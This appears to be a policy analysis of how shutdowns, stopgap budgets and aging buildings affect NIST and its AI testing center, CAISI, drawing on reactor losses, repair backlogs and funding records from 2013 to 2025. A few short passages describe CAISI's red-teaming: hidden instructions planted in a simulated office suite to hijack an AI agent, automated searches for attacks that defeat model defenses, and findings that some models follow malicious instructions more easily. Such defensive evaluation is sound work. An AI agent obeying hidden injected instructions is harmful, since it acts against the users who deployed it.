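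In practice, the department's lawyers and OMB decide whether an exception applies before GAO can review anything, and GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch. GAO ruled that the IRS had broken the law by processing tax payments in the 2018–19 shutdown, but the IRS processed them again in 2025. An exception for a particular urgent test is easier to defend than one for a whole center, but an administration that wants the broader exception can probably have it. If the administration lets testing stop, that is partly its own decision, at least where the facts would have supported an exception.

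### What closed at NIST

The effect of past shutdowns on NIST is clearest at its Center for Neutron Research in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The center's reactor produces beams of neutrons that reveal the atomic structure of materials. The center is one of only three such facilities in the country, and researchers book its instruments months ahead.

The 2013 shutdown lasted 16 days, from 1 to 16 October, and agencies furloughed about 850,000 federal employees for part of it, according to GAO's *2013 Government Shutdown* (2014). Academic and industrial researchers lost about 70 experiments at NIST's reactor, according to Physics Today's *Shutdown costs to research programs detailed in White House report*.

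The lapse that began just before Christmas 2018 lasted 35 days. Congress had already passed some of the funding bills, so only part of the government shut down, but the bill that funds NIST had not passed. About 800,000 federal employees either stayed home or worked without pay, and research inside NIST nearly stopped, according to the Biophysical Society's *Prolonged Washington shutdown hits science*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that only the people needed to shut down and monitor the reactor could work at the neutron center.

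*For scientists, the ripple effects of the government shutdown are still spreading* (Rosen, 2019) gives the most detailed account. The reactor was already off for holiday maintenance when the lapse began, and it did not restart in early January as planned. NIST told a committee of the center's users that 29 instruments had each lost 25 days of planned operation, a loss it valued at $3.5 million. That is about $4,800 per instrument per day. The center expected the closure to complicate its operations for at least six months and to delay about 35 research articles.

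Michael Hore, a materials scientist on that committee, said that more than 100 experiments were canceled and 200 to 300 researchers were directly affected. The reactor thus lost roughly four experiments a day in both shutdowns, so the immediate damage seems to have been roughly proportional to the length of the closure.

Much of the delay came after NIST reopened. Yumi Ijiri, a physicist at Oberlin College, had an experiment scheduled for February, several weeks after the lapse ended, but it could not go ahead because NIST's scientists had spent January at home instead of making custom parts and adapting their software. Hore expected his spring experiment to slip to the autumn as users whose experiments had been canceled took the places. One of his students needed the data to finish a doctorate and faced another semester or two of waiting. Matt Helgeson's students at the University of California,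 Santa Barbara had to throw away their samples, which took far more time than money to replace.

Even the possibility of another shutdown disrupted work. The January deal funded the government for only three weeks, so a Danish doctoral student postponed her February visit to mid-April in case the center closed again. Congress averted a second shutdown, but too late for her to keep the original date.

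By mid-February 2019 NIST had not released a detailed account of the effect on its own researchers. The loss in calibrations and standards work is therefore much harder to measure than the loss at the reactor, where canceled bookings can be counted. Some services of this kind don't rely on appropriated funds. A shutdown notice on NIST's website lists the program that accredits private testing and calibration laboratories among them.

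Other science agencies had similar trouble restarting. The National Science Foundation canceled more than 100 panels that were to review about 2,000 research proposals in January 2019, according to Physics Today's *Science agencies grapple with shutdown aftermath*. After the 2013 lapse, Physics Today reported that the Department of Energy and its contractors had probably lost at least three weeks of work because the nuclear weapons laboratories had to prepare to close safely and then prepare to resume.

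An AI evaluation doesn't depend on a reactor or on samples that can settle, so its technical restart should be faster. But its preparation is more like that of Ijiri's experiment, since evaluators have to build the test around a particular model and agree with the developer on access. The neutron center could also offer its users a later date, whereas nobody can reschedule a pre-deployment evaluation if the company releases the model during the lapse.

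### What the shutdowns cost

For the 2013 shutdown, OMB cited outside forecasters who expected it to reduce fourth-quarter economic growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, or $2 billion to $6 billion in lost output. The Journalist's Resource noted that OMB did not run its own model. Some accounts gave the loss as up to $24 billion, which was the same $6 billion expressed at an annual rate. OMB otherwise listed effects by sector in *Impacts and Costs of the October 2013 Federal Government Shutdown*, such as more than two million liters of alcoholic drinks stuck at ports without export certificates.

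The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2018–19 shutdown cost the economy several billion dollars, according to Eos. Such figures measure national output and don't show which tests a laboratory missed or whether it ran them later.

American Oversight's *In the Documents* describes a Senate report from autumn 2019, which found that the shutdown at NASA had cost taxpayers more than $244 million and resulted in 1,541 work-years of lost productivity. That is about $158,000 per work-year, close to what a technical employee might cost in pay and benefits, so the dollar figure seems to consist mainly of wages for time not worked. American Oversight also reports an estimated $1 million in damage at NASA from halted maintenance and inspections, which illustrates why agencies keep technicians on duty.

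There is little evidence on whether shutdowns lead staff to quit. A furlough report by the U.S. Geological Survey listed harm to hiring and retention among the effects of the 2018–19 lapse. That list is the agency's own and doesn't compare resignations after a shutdown with those in an ordinary year. For a small center that competes with AI companies for staff, departures could be the most lasting harm, but the evidence from 2013 and 2018–19 isn't enough to show how large it would be.

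The evidence is this thin partly because nobody had to collect it. GAO reviewed three departments after the 2013 shutdown and reported in 2014 that OMB staff had not directed agencies to record how they planned for and managed the shutdown, or what they had learned from it. Without a common record, each agency counted whatever was easiest.

Back pay is the best-documented cost. Furloughed employees missed a combined 6.6 million days of work in October 2013, and the government later paid them about $2 billion for those days, or $2.5 billion with benefits, according to Government Executive's *OMB Puts Shutdown's Federal Payroll Cost at $2.5 Billion* (2013). Including benefits, that is nearly $380 per missed day. An agency that gets its normal appropriation after a lapse therefore spends much of its usual payroll on less than a full year's work.

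Furloughed employees long depended on Congress to grant back pay after each shutdown. On 16 January 2019, during the 35-day lapse, Congress added a guarantee of back pay to the Antideficiency Act. Nine days later it added the words "subject to the enactment of appropriations Acts ending the lapse", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

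## NIST's aging buildings and the money to repair them

Each instrument at NIST's neutron center lost 25 days of planned operation in the 2018–19 shutdown. A fuel accident at the center's reactor in 2021 led to far more lost time. The center was still preparing to return to service in March 2026, according to *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026), the record of a meeting of NIST's outside advisers. Old equipment lengthened the repair. Vanek (2026) reports in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* that staff found corrosion and welding faults in a plug that shields the reactor, and that the restart had to wait for replacement parts.

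A failure in NIST's buildings can thus stop research there for much longer than a missed budget deadline can. It may also stop AI testing, depending on what that testing needs from the buildings.

### Two old campuses

NIST's headquarters campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, has 62 buildings and other structures, 26 of which date from 1962 to 1966. Construction of its smaller campus in Boulder, Colorado, began in 1951. Together they have 4.6 million square feet of space, about two-thirds as much as the Pentagon. These figures come from the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), the most thorough outside study of NIST's buildings. Of Boulder's 11 laboratory buildings, only one, which opened in 2012, was fit for precision measurement. Some Boulder staff worked in "temporary" buildings that had served as construction offices in the 1950s.

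Federal agencies grade their buildings with a simple formula:

condition index = 100 × (1 − cost of needed repairs ÷ cost of replacing the building)

In March 2026 NIST's buildings had an overall condition score of 72 and a maintenance backlog of $1.7 billion, according to NIST. A building that would cost $50 million to replace scores 72 if it needs $14 million of repairs. The Department of Commerce's goal is a score of at least 90 for NIST's laboratories and 80 for its other buildings.

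The index mainly measures the cost of returning a building to its original design. A laboratory from the 1960s could be in perfect repair and still lack the humidity control that a modern quantum experiment needs. NIST therefore also estimates the cost of modernizing its campuses, which it puts at $5 billion.

NIST's repair backlog has more than doubled in six years. Vaughn put it at $774.4 million in *Facilities Overview* (2020) and at $834.5 million in a second *Facilities Overview* (2021). The buildings may not have decayed that fast, because the same repair costs more each year and inspections had become more thorough. In 2020 Vaughn, who ran NIST's facilities office, expected the figure to rise because inspectors were surveying the campuses in full. NIST also has a shorter list of the most essential repairs, which Vanek puts at $678 million.

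### The National Academies' assessment

Congress requested the National Academies' study in a report accompanying the fiscal 2021 appropriations act. NIST sponsored it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). A 12-member committee met 12 times over 18 months, according to MeriTalk. Its members toured both campuses, questioned researchers and facilities staff, reviewed NIST's project plans and cost estimates, and interviewed managers at comparable institutions.

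The committee found that 63 percent of NIST's research facilities and 69 percent of its other facilities fell below the department's standard. Not all of them were necessarily in poor condition, since a laboratory that scores 85 also falls below the standard. Vaughn had put the share in poor to critical condition at about 58 percent in 2020.

Researchers told the committee that they lost 10 to 40 percent of their working time to bad facilities, typically 20 percent, or one day a week. They spent that time repeating measurements, making their own repairs and working around faults. In Boulder, one laboratory assembled radiation sensors for Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos in a 1950s room without humidity control. Static electricity in the dry winter air damaged the devices, and the team lost three months before it installed household humidifiers. In Gaithersburg, a group measuring COVID-19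 spike proteins around the clock had temperature controls from 1966 that couldn't remove the heat from its instruments. Recalibrating the instruments took about 10 percent of the staff's effort.

These examples make a substantial loss believable, but the committee based the 20 percent figure on impressions from its visits rather than on time records. The researchers stood to gain from better laboratories, and they were reluctant to estimate the wider harm to science or the economy. In March 2026 NIST's advisers were still discussing how to quantify the effect of substandard facilities on its work.

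The committee endorsed spending $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance and repair, and another $300 million to $400 million a year on major renovations and new buildings, in 2022 prices. The total was $420 million to $550 million a year for about 12 years. That may be optimistic, because the construction plan listed 30 projects costing $5.125 billion, which would take nearly 13 years at $400 million a year and 17 years at $300 million. The committee also warned that the repair figure might be "seriously understated".

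The National Academies looked for mismanagement by NIST's facilities office and found none, as AIP also reported. They blamed a long shortage of money and held both Congress and the White House responsible, since Presidents had requested only a fraction of what the buildings needed. NIST's growth made the shortage worse because, according to Vaughn, 27 percent of its building space was less than 20 years old and had come without extra money to operate and maintain it.

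Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. NIST's advisory committee called the funding for facilities "alarming" and "critical" as early as 2002. According to FacilitiesNet's *Maintenance Woes Hamper NIST Laboratories*, a panel that reviewed NIST's physics divisions in Boulder concluded that JILA, NIST's joint institute with the University of Colorado, could probably no longer postpone repairs and remain successful. GAO added the condition of federal buildings to its list of high-risk problems in 2025 (Hounsell 2025, *GAO Spotlights Deferred Maintenance in Federal Buildings*), but that judgment concerns the government as a whole.

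### What is left for repairs

NIST's construction account (CRF) received $87.8 million for the institute's own buildings in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Much of this pays for routine upkeep, including the salaries of about 150 facilities staff, so only the remainder can reduce the backlog. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and come from Vanek, Gates and Szakal and NIST's 2027 budget request.

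| Fiscal year | For NIST's buildings | Annual upkeep | Left for repair projects | Share of the recommended $420–550 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 enacted | 87.8 | about 53 | about 34 | 16–21 percent |
| 2026 enacted | 128.0 | 53–57 | 71–75 | 23–30 percent |
| 2027 request | 87.8 | 53.8 | 33.9 | 16–21 percent |

The House committee's bill for 2027 also provides $87.8 million. Because upkeep is funded first, cutting the account by less than a third would reduce the money for repair projects by more than half.

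The largest share of the $33.9 million in the 2027 request, $8.6 million, would pay for new building controls at the Advanced Measurement Laboratory in Gaithersburg, which opened in 2004 and is one of NIST's best buildings. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning would get $7.7 million, emergency repairs $5.5 million, elevators $5.5 million, roofs and other exterior work $4.0 million, and fire alarms and other safety work $2.6 million. NIST would delay lower-priority projects and spread others over more years.

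At that rate, NIST would need 20 years to finish the $678 million shortlist and 50 years to clear the $1.7 billion backlog, even if no new repairs were needed and prices didn't rise. If construction prices rose by 2 percent a year, the cost of the backlog would grow by $34 million in the first year, canceling out all the repairs in the 2027 request.

The 2026 appropriation was an improvement. Vanek, NIST's acting head of management resources, described its $128 million as "aligned" with the National Academies' target for maintenance. This is true only if one ignores inflation. The target is a range in 2022 prices, and a 7 percent rise in building costs since then would put $128 million below the bottom of it. The larger part of the recommendation was for construction and major renovation, for which NIST last received money in 2018.

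### Late money and too little money

Building work is more exposed to continuing resolutions than most research because it involves large contracts that run for years. A CR's ban on new starts probably doesn't prevent NIST from replacing another roof, since repair is an existing program. But a renovation costing more than $40 million belongs to a separate budget line that had no money in the previous year, so NIST would probably need an exception to begin one.

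Contract timing affects smaller projects too. At the 2026 rate, the standard formula provides about $25 million for repairs and upkeep during the 72 days of the current CR. Upkeep would use nearly $11 million, leaving about $14 million for repairs. That is roughly half of the $27 million NIST planned to spend in 2026 on the Gaithersburg utility plant and chiller improvements in Boulder. NIST could divide the work into phases or draw on carryover, but it couldn't fund all of it at once from the CR. A delay of a few months may also push roofing into the winter, or chiller work into the summer, when laboratories need the chillers most.

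Delay also makes projects more expensive. If construction costs rise by 4 percent a year, a late budget that delays a $20 million project by three months adds only about $200,000. If the project waits ten years for money, it would cost nearly $30 million.

In a 2020 report, NIST's advisers blamed the slow progress on "an unstable and unpredictable funding stream" and inefficient procurement, and asked for $160 million to $180 million a year in base funding. Stable funding would help managers plan, but $87.8 million a year would be too little even if it arrived every 1 October.

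NIST operated under CRs for all of fiscal 2025 but still managed to commit its money for repairs and upkeep. It obligated $88.6 million against an appropriation of $87.8 million, and the unobligated balance in its construction account barely changed. The CRs did carry forward an inadequate amount, but a regular appropriations act had set the same figure for 2024, and the President requested it again for 2026 and 2027.

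A full-year CR for fiscal 2027 would benefit NIST's buildings as well as its laboratories, providing about $40 million more for repairs than either the President's request or the House bill.

According to Gates and Szakal, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan on 16 June 2026, 144 days after the 2026 appropriation became law. The preceding CR had lasted half as long. It is unclear how much repair work had to wait for the plan.

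### Two failures and their causes

On 17 December 2025, high winds damaged power lines around Boulder, and the risk of wildfire led to further shutoffs. NIST's campus lost outside power. A standby generator that supported the time service then failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns of potential inaccuracies on Boulder time servers after power failure*. NIST calculates its time standard from 16 atomic clocks on the campus. NIST physicist Jeff Sherman told Michigan Public (2025) that the clocks kept running on batteries, but that some lost their connection to the systems that measure and distribute the time.

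Two days later Sherman announced that Boulder's time scale had failed. In the message quoted in *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power* (2025), he wrote that he would try to disable the campus's internet time servers to stop them from spreading the wrong time. Staff still on site started a reserve diesel generator, and outside power was back by 21 December. The time scale had drifted by 4.8 microseconds, an error that matters to only some users. Sherman's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025) reported that the separate clocks in Fort Collins and Gaithersburg were unaffected.

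The weather started this failure, and the broken generator made it worse. It is not established why the generator failed, so neither age nor a lack of repair money is a proven cause. The National Academies had already reported in 2023 that Boulder had intermittent power outages about once a month, and had recommended a more reliable supply. In March 2026, NIST was still planning better backup power for the campus. The outage happened five weeks after the 2025 shutdown ended and while NIST was under a CR, but nothing in NIST's account suggests that either contributed.

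Water from a leaking roof put an electron microscope that NIST used in research supporting semiconductor manufacturing out of service for six months. Unnoticed corrosion later started a fire in its high-voltage circuits, which destroyed it. The National Academies blamed the loss on a lack of attention to roof maintenance and estimated that a replacement would cost $2.5 million. That is more than 60 percent of what the 2027 budget request includes for roofs and exterior work across the institute.

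### Does AI testing depend on these buildings?

The strategy that NIST officials presented to the advisory committee in March 2026 treats old buildings as an obstacle to AI research. According to the strategy, AI and quantum science both need high power, precise temperature and humidity control, and protection from vibration. Quantum experiments plausibly need all of these. Computers that run AI models need power and cooling, but not a room built for precision measurement.

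CAISI's tests are mostly software. NIST (2026) described two examples in a briefing on its AI programs. For one set of experiments, CAISI staff built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent working there. The other example is a system that automatically searches for attacks that defeat a model's defenses. Either could run in a rented data center as well as in Gaithersburg, if the security was adequate.

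It is unclear where CAISI gets its computing. The briefing lists cloud and on-site options for NIST researchers in general but doesn't connect either to CAISI's tests. If evaluators use an unreleased model through its developer's servers, much of the heaviest computing takes place outside NIST. The condition of the Gaithersburg campus matters more if they run the model on machines there. The National Academies found that the campus utility plant couldn't supply backup power to the laboratories.

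The location of CAISI's secure rooms is also unclear. CAISI leads a task force on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Those agencies have their own classified facilities, so CAISI may be able to borrow space. According to the minutes, NIST provides "the infrastructure" for such agencies to probe AI models, but the word could refer to buildings, computers or software.

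NIST's budget plans give little sign that a lack of space is limiting CAISI. The increase requested for the center in 2027 includes no money for rent, land or structures, so NIST apparently expects to house the 34 new staff in space it already has or can use elsewhere. None of the six repair items in the same request is specifically for AI testing, although the center might benefit from general work on ventilation or safety.

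There is little evidence so far that NIST's repair backlog directly affects AI testing. The National Academies finished their study before NIST had an AI testing center, so their estimate of lost working time doesn't cover the center's staff. A power cut could interrupt a test, but evaluators could usually rerun it within days, unless the developer was about to release the model.

Two indirect effects are more likely. The National Academies concluded that poor facilities make it harder for NIST to attract and keep staff, although an AI engineer who can work on a laptop may care less about the buildings than a physicist whose experiment depends on the conditions in the room. NIST also charges its programs, including the laboratory account that funds CAISI, for some of the cost of operating its buildings. If old buildings cost more to run, less money is left for research and testing.

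## Starting an AI testing institute on stopgap money, 2023 to September 2025

When the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government was running on a continuing resolution (CR), and Congress had not approved any money for the institute. Agencies were still operating at fiscal 2023 funding levels when the full-year bill came to a vote in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*. NIST therefore had to start the institute with its existing money and staff.

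### The first four months

NIST had room in its budget to do this. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) shows that its laboratory account began fiscal 2024 with $145.7 million left over from earlier years, including $114.6 million in the laboratory programs. Some of the leftover money may have been set aside for other work, since Congress had added $40 million of disaster money the year before. But a small new team would have cost little by comparison. Pay and benefits in NIST's AI, quantum and biotechnology programs averaged about $238,000 per full-time equivalent in fiscal 2025. At that rate, ten people would have cost about $800,000 for four months.

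The account also had vacant posts, with 2,808 positions in fiscal 2023 but only 2,490 full-time equivalents of actual work. Under a CR, NIST could still lend the institute staff from other laboratories or hire into vacancies. Its budget documents don't show how many people it assigned to the institute by either method.

The ban on new starts does not seem to have been an obstacle. It applies to new projects and activities, and NIST was already working on how to measure and manage AI risks. In the President's 2025 budget, the Office of Management and Budget described the institute as a way to put NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework into practice.

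NIST could begin with planning and research that clearly belonged to its earlier AI work. Testing companies' unreleased models arguably went well beyond writing a framework, and the same budget referred to money to "establish" the institute, several months after the administration had announced it. But NIST signed its first testing agreements only in August 2024, after Congress had approved funding.

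### Up to $10 million from existing funds

In January 2024, senators asked the Appropriations Committee for $10 million in initial funding for the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Democrats Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds praised the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. President Biden signed the appropriations act on 9 March 2024, as part of a $460 billion package described by Ripon Advance.

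The act provided "up to" $10 million, which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called a down payment. According to the June 2024 edition of NIST's budget slides, by Gates and Szakal, the money came from "reprogramming" NIST's base laboratory funds. Congress had let NIST spend money already in that account on the institute but had not given it any extra.

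Congress also cut the laboratories' budget that year, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. If the institute received its full $10 million, $847.2 million was left for the laboratories' other work, nearly 5 percent less than in 2023. This gave the rest of NIST a reason to resent the institute, or at least to hope that the institute's next increase would come from somewhere else.

Supporters of the institute sometimes made the cut sound larger. In a coalition letter to Congress, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) cited an overall cut to NIST of more than 10 percent in fiscal 2024. That figure is correct if earmarks are included. Without them, NIST's budget fell by about 6 percent, and much of that decrease was in funding for its buildings.

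### A request for almost five times as much

For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards. The added money was nearly five times the institute's $10 million. At the average cost used above, the 44 staff would have cost about $10.5 million a year, leaving about $37 million for things like testing infrastructure, which Gates and Szakal listed among the purposes.

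It is unclear whether the institute would have received the whole increase. *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL, reported $50 million for the institute itself, while NIST's documents describe a broader AI program with the institute at its center. The President's budget put AI spending across the Department of Commerce at $65 million.

NIST had to write this request before it knew its 2024 budget, so it used the CR rate as its baseline. By the time Congress considered the request, the 2024 act had cut the laboratories' funding. Reaching the requested $975 million would have required an increase of almost 14 percent, compared with less than 10 percent from the 2023 level.

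In April 2024, more than 80 companies, universities and other organizations signed a letter asking Congress to fund the request in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). But the law capped total discretionary spending in fiscal 2024 and 2025, so any increase for NIST had to compete with other programs.

### Why the institute turned to a modernization fund

In July 2024 the institute won $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 mainly to help agencies replace old computer systems. According to MeriTalk, the fund received a one-time $1 billion boost in 2021. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, oversees the fund's awards with a board of government technology officials.

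The new testing institute had no old computers to replace, so the case for the award was that it would help other agencies use AI. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) argued that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that a central resource would spare each from developing its own. GSA predicted savings of billions of dollars but gave no calculation. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) acknowledged that the fund was "expanding its portfolio beyond traditional modernization efforts". The fund's call for AI proposals had drawn inquiries from 40 agencies, and the report concluded that all civilian agencies wanted guidance.

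The fund suited a small unit. Agencies compete for its money by submitting proposals, so the institute did not have to wait for Congress to pass the 2025 bill, which was still months away at best. The award also didn't have to come out of another NIST laboratory's budget, and an amount that is trivial for a large department could double the institute's annual funding. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the money would "build the foundation" of the institute, even though it had existed for eight months and already had an appropriation.

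But the fund pays in installments as projects reach agreed milestones, and a one-time award is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. The fund also favors work that is useful to federal agencies, which overlaps only partly with testing a company's unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. And it still depended on Congress, since its authority later expired and had to wait for an extension.

NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA "for IT modernization", which is presumably part of the award. They show no such transfer planned for fiscal 2026. The other $5.7 million may have arrived before October 2024 or through another account, or the fund may not have released it.

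| Date | Amount | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 act | NIST moved it from existing laboratory funds |
| March 2024 | $47.7 million | President's request for fiscal 2025 | Congress did not provide it |
| July 2024 | $10 million | Technology Modernization Fund | $4.3 million apparently reached NIST in fiscal 2025 |
| June 2025 | $10 million | NIST's plan for fiscal 2025 | NIST assigned it to AI from existing laboratory funds |

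### Testing under a short CR

NIST announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Fiscal 2025 began a month later under another CR, which ran until 20 December.

The institute published its first two evaluations of frontier models during that CR, both jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The two institutes had access to both models before release and tested their abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. For Claude, they also tested how well the safeguards held up.

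These tests are good evidence that a short CR need not stop an AI testing center. The institute already had staff, a funded program and agreements with the developers, so it was continuing existing work. But the CR kept it from receiving the 44 additional positions in the autumn. With more people it might have tested the models in greater depth, or tested others, but the two reports are not enough to tell. Sharing the work with the British may also have made up for some of what the institute lacked.

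### How the full-year CR replaced the 2025 bills

When fiscal 2025 began, the House Appropriations Committee had approved all twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate committee had approved eleven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). The House had passed five, but the Senate had not considered any on the floor. A second CR, enacted on 21 December 2024, extended funding to 14 March 2025, and neither chamber took further formal action on the regular bills.

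On 8 March the House committee published a CR for the rest of the fiscal year. The House passed it three days later, 217 to 213, without considering floor amendments. The Senate rejected four amendments and passed it on 14 March, 54 to 46. President Trump signed it the next day, so the two chambers never had to settle their differences over NIST.

Congress's *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025) gave most accounts the same amount as in 2024. NIST's laboratories therefore got $857.2 million again, without the $47.7 million requested for AI or the $26 million that NIST had requested to cover rising costs in the laboratory account.

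The CR was the immediate reason the institute got no increase, but a regular appropriations bill might not have provided one either. The House Appropriations Committee's bill gave NIST $83.5 million less than the President had requested and $45 million less than in 2024. But it raised the laboratory account, so a compromise could have included some money for AI, though probably less than the administration wanted. By March 2025, the administration that made the request had left office, and its successor had no obligation to support it. In May 2025, Public Knowledge and its partners were still asking Congress for the same $47.7 million.

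The full-year CR was less restrictive than a short one in two ways. It ruled out only activities that Congress had "specifically prohibited" in 2024, rather than all new starts, and it left out the usual limits on committing money early. NIST could legally have expanded AI testing considerably by shifting funds from other laboratories, subject to the conditions that continued from 2024, but it had no new money for the purpose.

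### Who divided the money

The full-year CR came without the usual explanatory statement on how to divide each account, and the House and Senate committee reports on the abandoned bills did not apply. The conditions in the 2024 act remained in force. In May 2025, Public Knowledge described the allowance of up to $10 million for the institute, which set no minimum, as existing law. The executive branch had more freedom than usual to decide how much of the account the institute would get.

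The act gave the Department of Commerce 45 days, until 29 April, to send the appropriations committees a spending plan by program. On 11 June, with more than two-thirds of the fiscal year over, slides by Gates and Szakal still gave only an estimated date for Congress to approve the plan and for the funds to go to NIST.

Under the plan, NIST would invest $10 million of its base laboratory money in AI and $8 million in quantum science. The AI figure equals the maximum that Congress had set for the institute in 2024, which suggests that officials kept the old allocation rather than reassessing how much testing was worth. But the slide describes AI work in general without mentioning the institute, which the 2024 slide had named as the recipient. NIST's later budget documents list the center's base funding as $11 million.

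Congress caused part of the delay by taking five and a half months to settle the year's budget. But the laboratories' total was known after 15 March, and the remaining time went into the spending plan. The executive branch controlled most of that process, though Congress also had to approve the plan.

### Staff losses

By May 2025, NIST had lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss than permanent staff. The voluntary programs offered early retirement, payments for leaving, or deferred resignation, under which employees stopped working but stayed on the payroll for some months.

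The total covers all of NIST and doesn't show how many people left the AI institute. The institute was probably more exposed than most of NIST to the cuts to probationary staff, because it had existed for little more than a year and must have recruited many of its people recently. It may have been less exposed to early retirements for the same reason.

NIST's laboratory account paid for 2,218 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025, 11 percent fewer than in 2023. Because this figure is an average for the year, it understates how far staffing had fallen by September. Someone who left in April still counted for about half a year, and people on deferred resignation may have counted for longer.

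The budget law can explain only a small part of these departures. NIST had estimated that it needed about $30 million to cover rising costs across all its accounts in 2025. If it had covered all of that by cutting jobs, at $238,000 each, it would have lost about 130 people, less than a third of the number who left. The laboratories' unspent balance also grew during the year, from $51.2 million to $81.0 million.

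The administration's personnel policy was therefore the main cause of staff losses on this scale. Flat funding may still have affected individual decisions, since an engineer who sees no prospect of growth has more reason to accept an offer to leave. In its budget request for 2026, the administration also proposed cutting NIST's total funding by 28 percent, which probably gave staff another reason to leave.

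### Money that AI programs did not use

NIST left $12.8 million of its fiscal 2025 AI funding unobligated. That funding covers more than the testing center, but the unobligated amount exceeds the center's annual budget. AI had 6 percent of the laboratory money but accounted for over 40 percent of the growth in the unspent balance.

NIST obligated 75 percent of its AI appropriation and 97 percent of its quantum science appropriation, though both programs had about 83 percent of their positions filled. The shares filled are so similar across NIST's programs that they may reflect a formula for dividing up staff rather than a count of who worked where. They are therefore weak evidence about AI staffing, and about whether vacancies explain the lower AI figure.

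The late spending plan doesn't explain the difference well either, because quantum science was waiting for the same plan and was also due to receive new investment. A cause specific to AI seems more likely. The change in the center's mission may have delayed contracts, managers may have had trouble finding suitable specialists, or the money may have been for grants that NIST intended to award later. One year of figures for a single budget line isn't enough to identify the cause, but it does make it hard to argue that AI work at NIST was short of money in 2025. The testing center itself could still have been short if the unspent funds belonged to other parts of the AI program.

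### A new administration's priorities

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The permission to spend up to $10 million survived because it came from Congress, and the full-year CR extended it two months later. The administration could have spent less, but it kept the institute and changed its purpose.

When Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, the US Department of Commerce described its new tasks without mentioning money. CAISI was to lead "unclassified evaluations", concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The 2024 budget slides had listed AI safety research among the institute's main purposes, but the new description did not include it under that name. It also omitted helping agencies adopt AI responsibly, the purpose of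 the modernization fund's award, although CAISI was still to develop evaluation methods with other agencies.

The budget did not cause these changes. Lutnick would have been just as free to rename the institute and change its priorities if it had received a full-year appropriation with the entire $47.7 million. The new name also did not necessarily mean less testing. The department kept tasks close to what the institute had tested in Claude and o1, and the assessment of foreign models became more prominent.

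CAISI published its main evaluation under the new priorities on 30 September 2025, more than nine months after the report on o1 and a few hours before NIST's funding lapsed at the end of the fiscal year. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's were less capable, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity, and much easier to manipulate into following malicious instructions. Anyone could download the DeepSeek models, so CAISI could test them without the developer's cooperation and had no release date to meet.

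## NIST and its AI testing center in the 43-day shutdown of 2025

NIST's funding lapsed at midnight on 30 September 2025. The House had passed a CR to keep the government open for seven more weeks. Senate Democrats voted against it because they wanted Congress to renew expiring health insurance tax credits, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025). The dispute did not concern NIST or AI. The lapse ended on 12 November after 43 days, eight more than the previous record in 2018–19. Congress had passed none of the twelve funding bills this time, so the lapse affected every department.

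### One NIST employee in three

Under the Department of Commerce's new shutdown plan, dated 29 September, NIST would keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees (34.5 percent) at work, Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans*. The total of 3,426 is about 700 higher than the number of positions in NIST's three main accounts, presumably because it includes people paid from semiconductor subsidies, from fees or by other agencies.

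NIST's furlough rate, about 65 percent, was lower than that of most science agencies. The Department of Commerce as a whole planned to furlough about 81 percent of its staff, or 34,711 people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). Scientific American reported rates of 83 percent at NASA, 86 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency, 78 percent at the National Institutes of Health and 54 percent at NOAA.

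Headcount is a poor measure of how much research continued. The plan stopped most research at NIST, according to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech*. The offices that subsidize chip factories and semiconductor research stayed open because the CHIPS Act of 2022 had already funded them. If the department followed its 2023 plan in other respects, many of the remaining staff were looking after buildings and equipment.

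### The exception for AI testing

The plan also allowed "certain activities" of CAISI to continue if they were "funded through means other than annual appropriations". This permission depended on the funding source, not on how dangerous a model might be. Staff on those activities were therefore exempt and would be paid on time.

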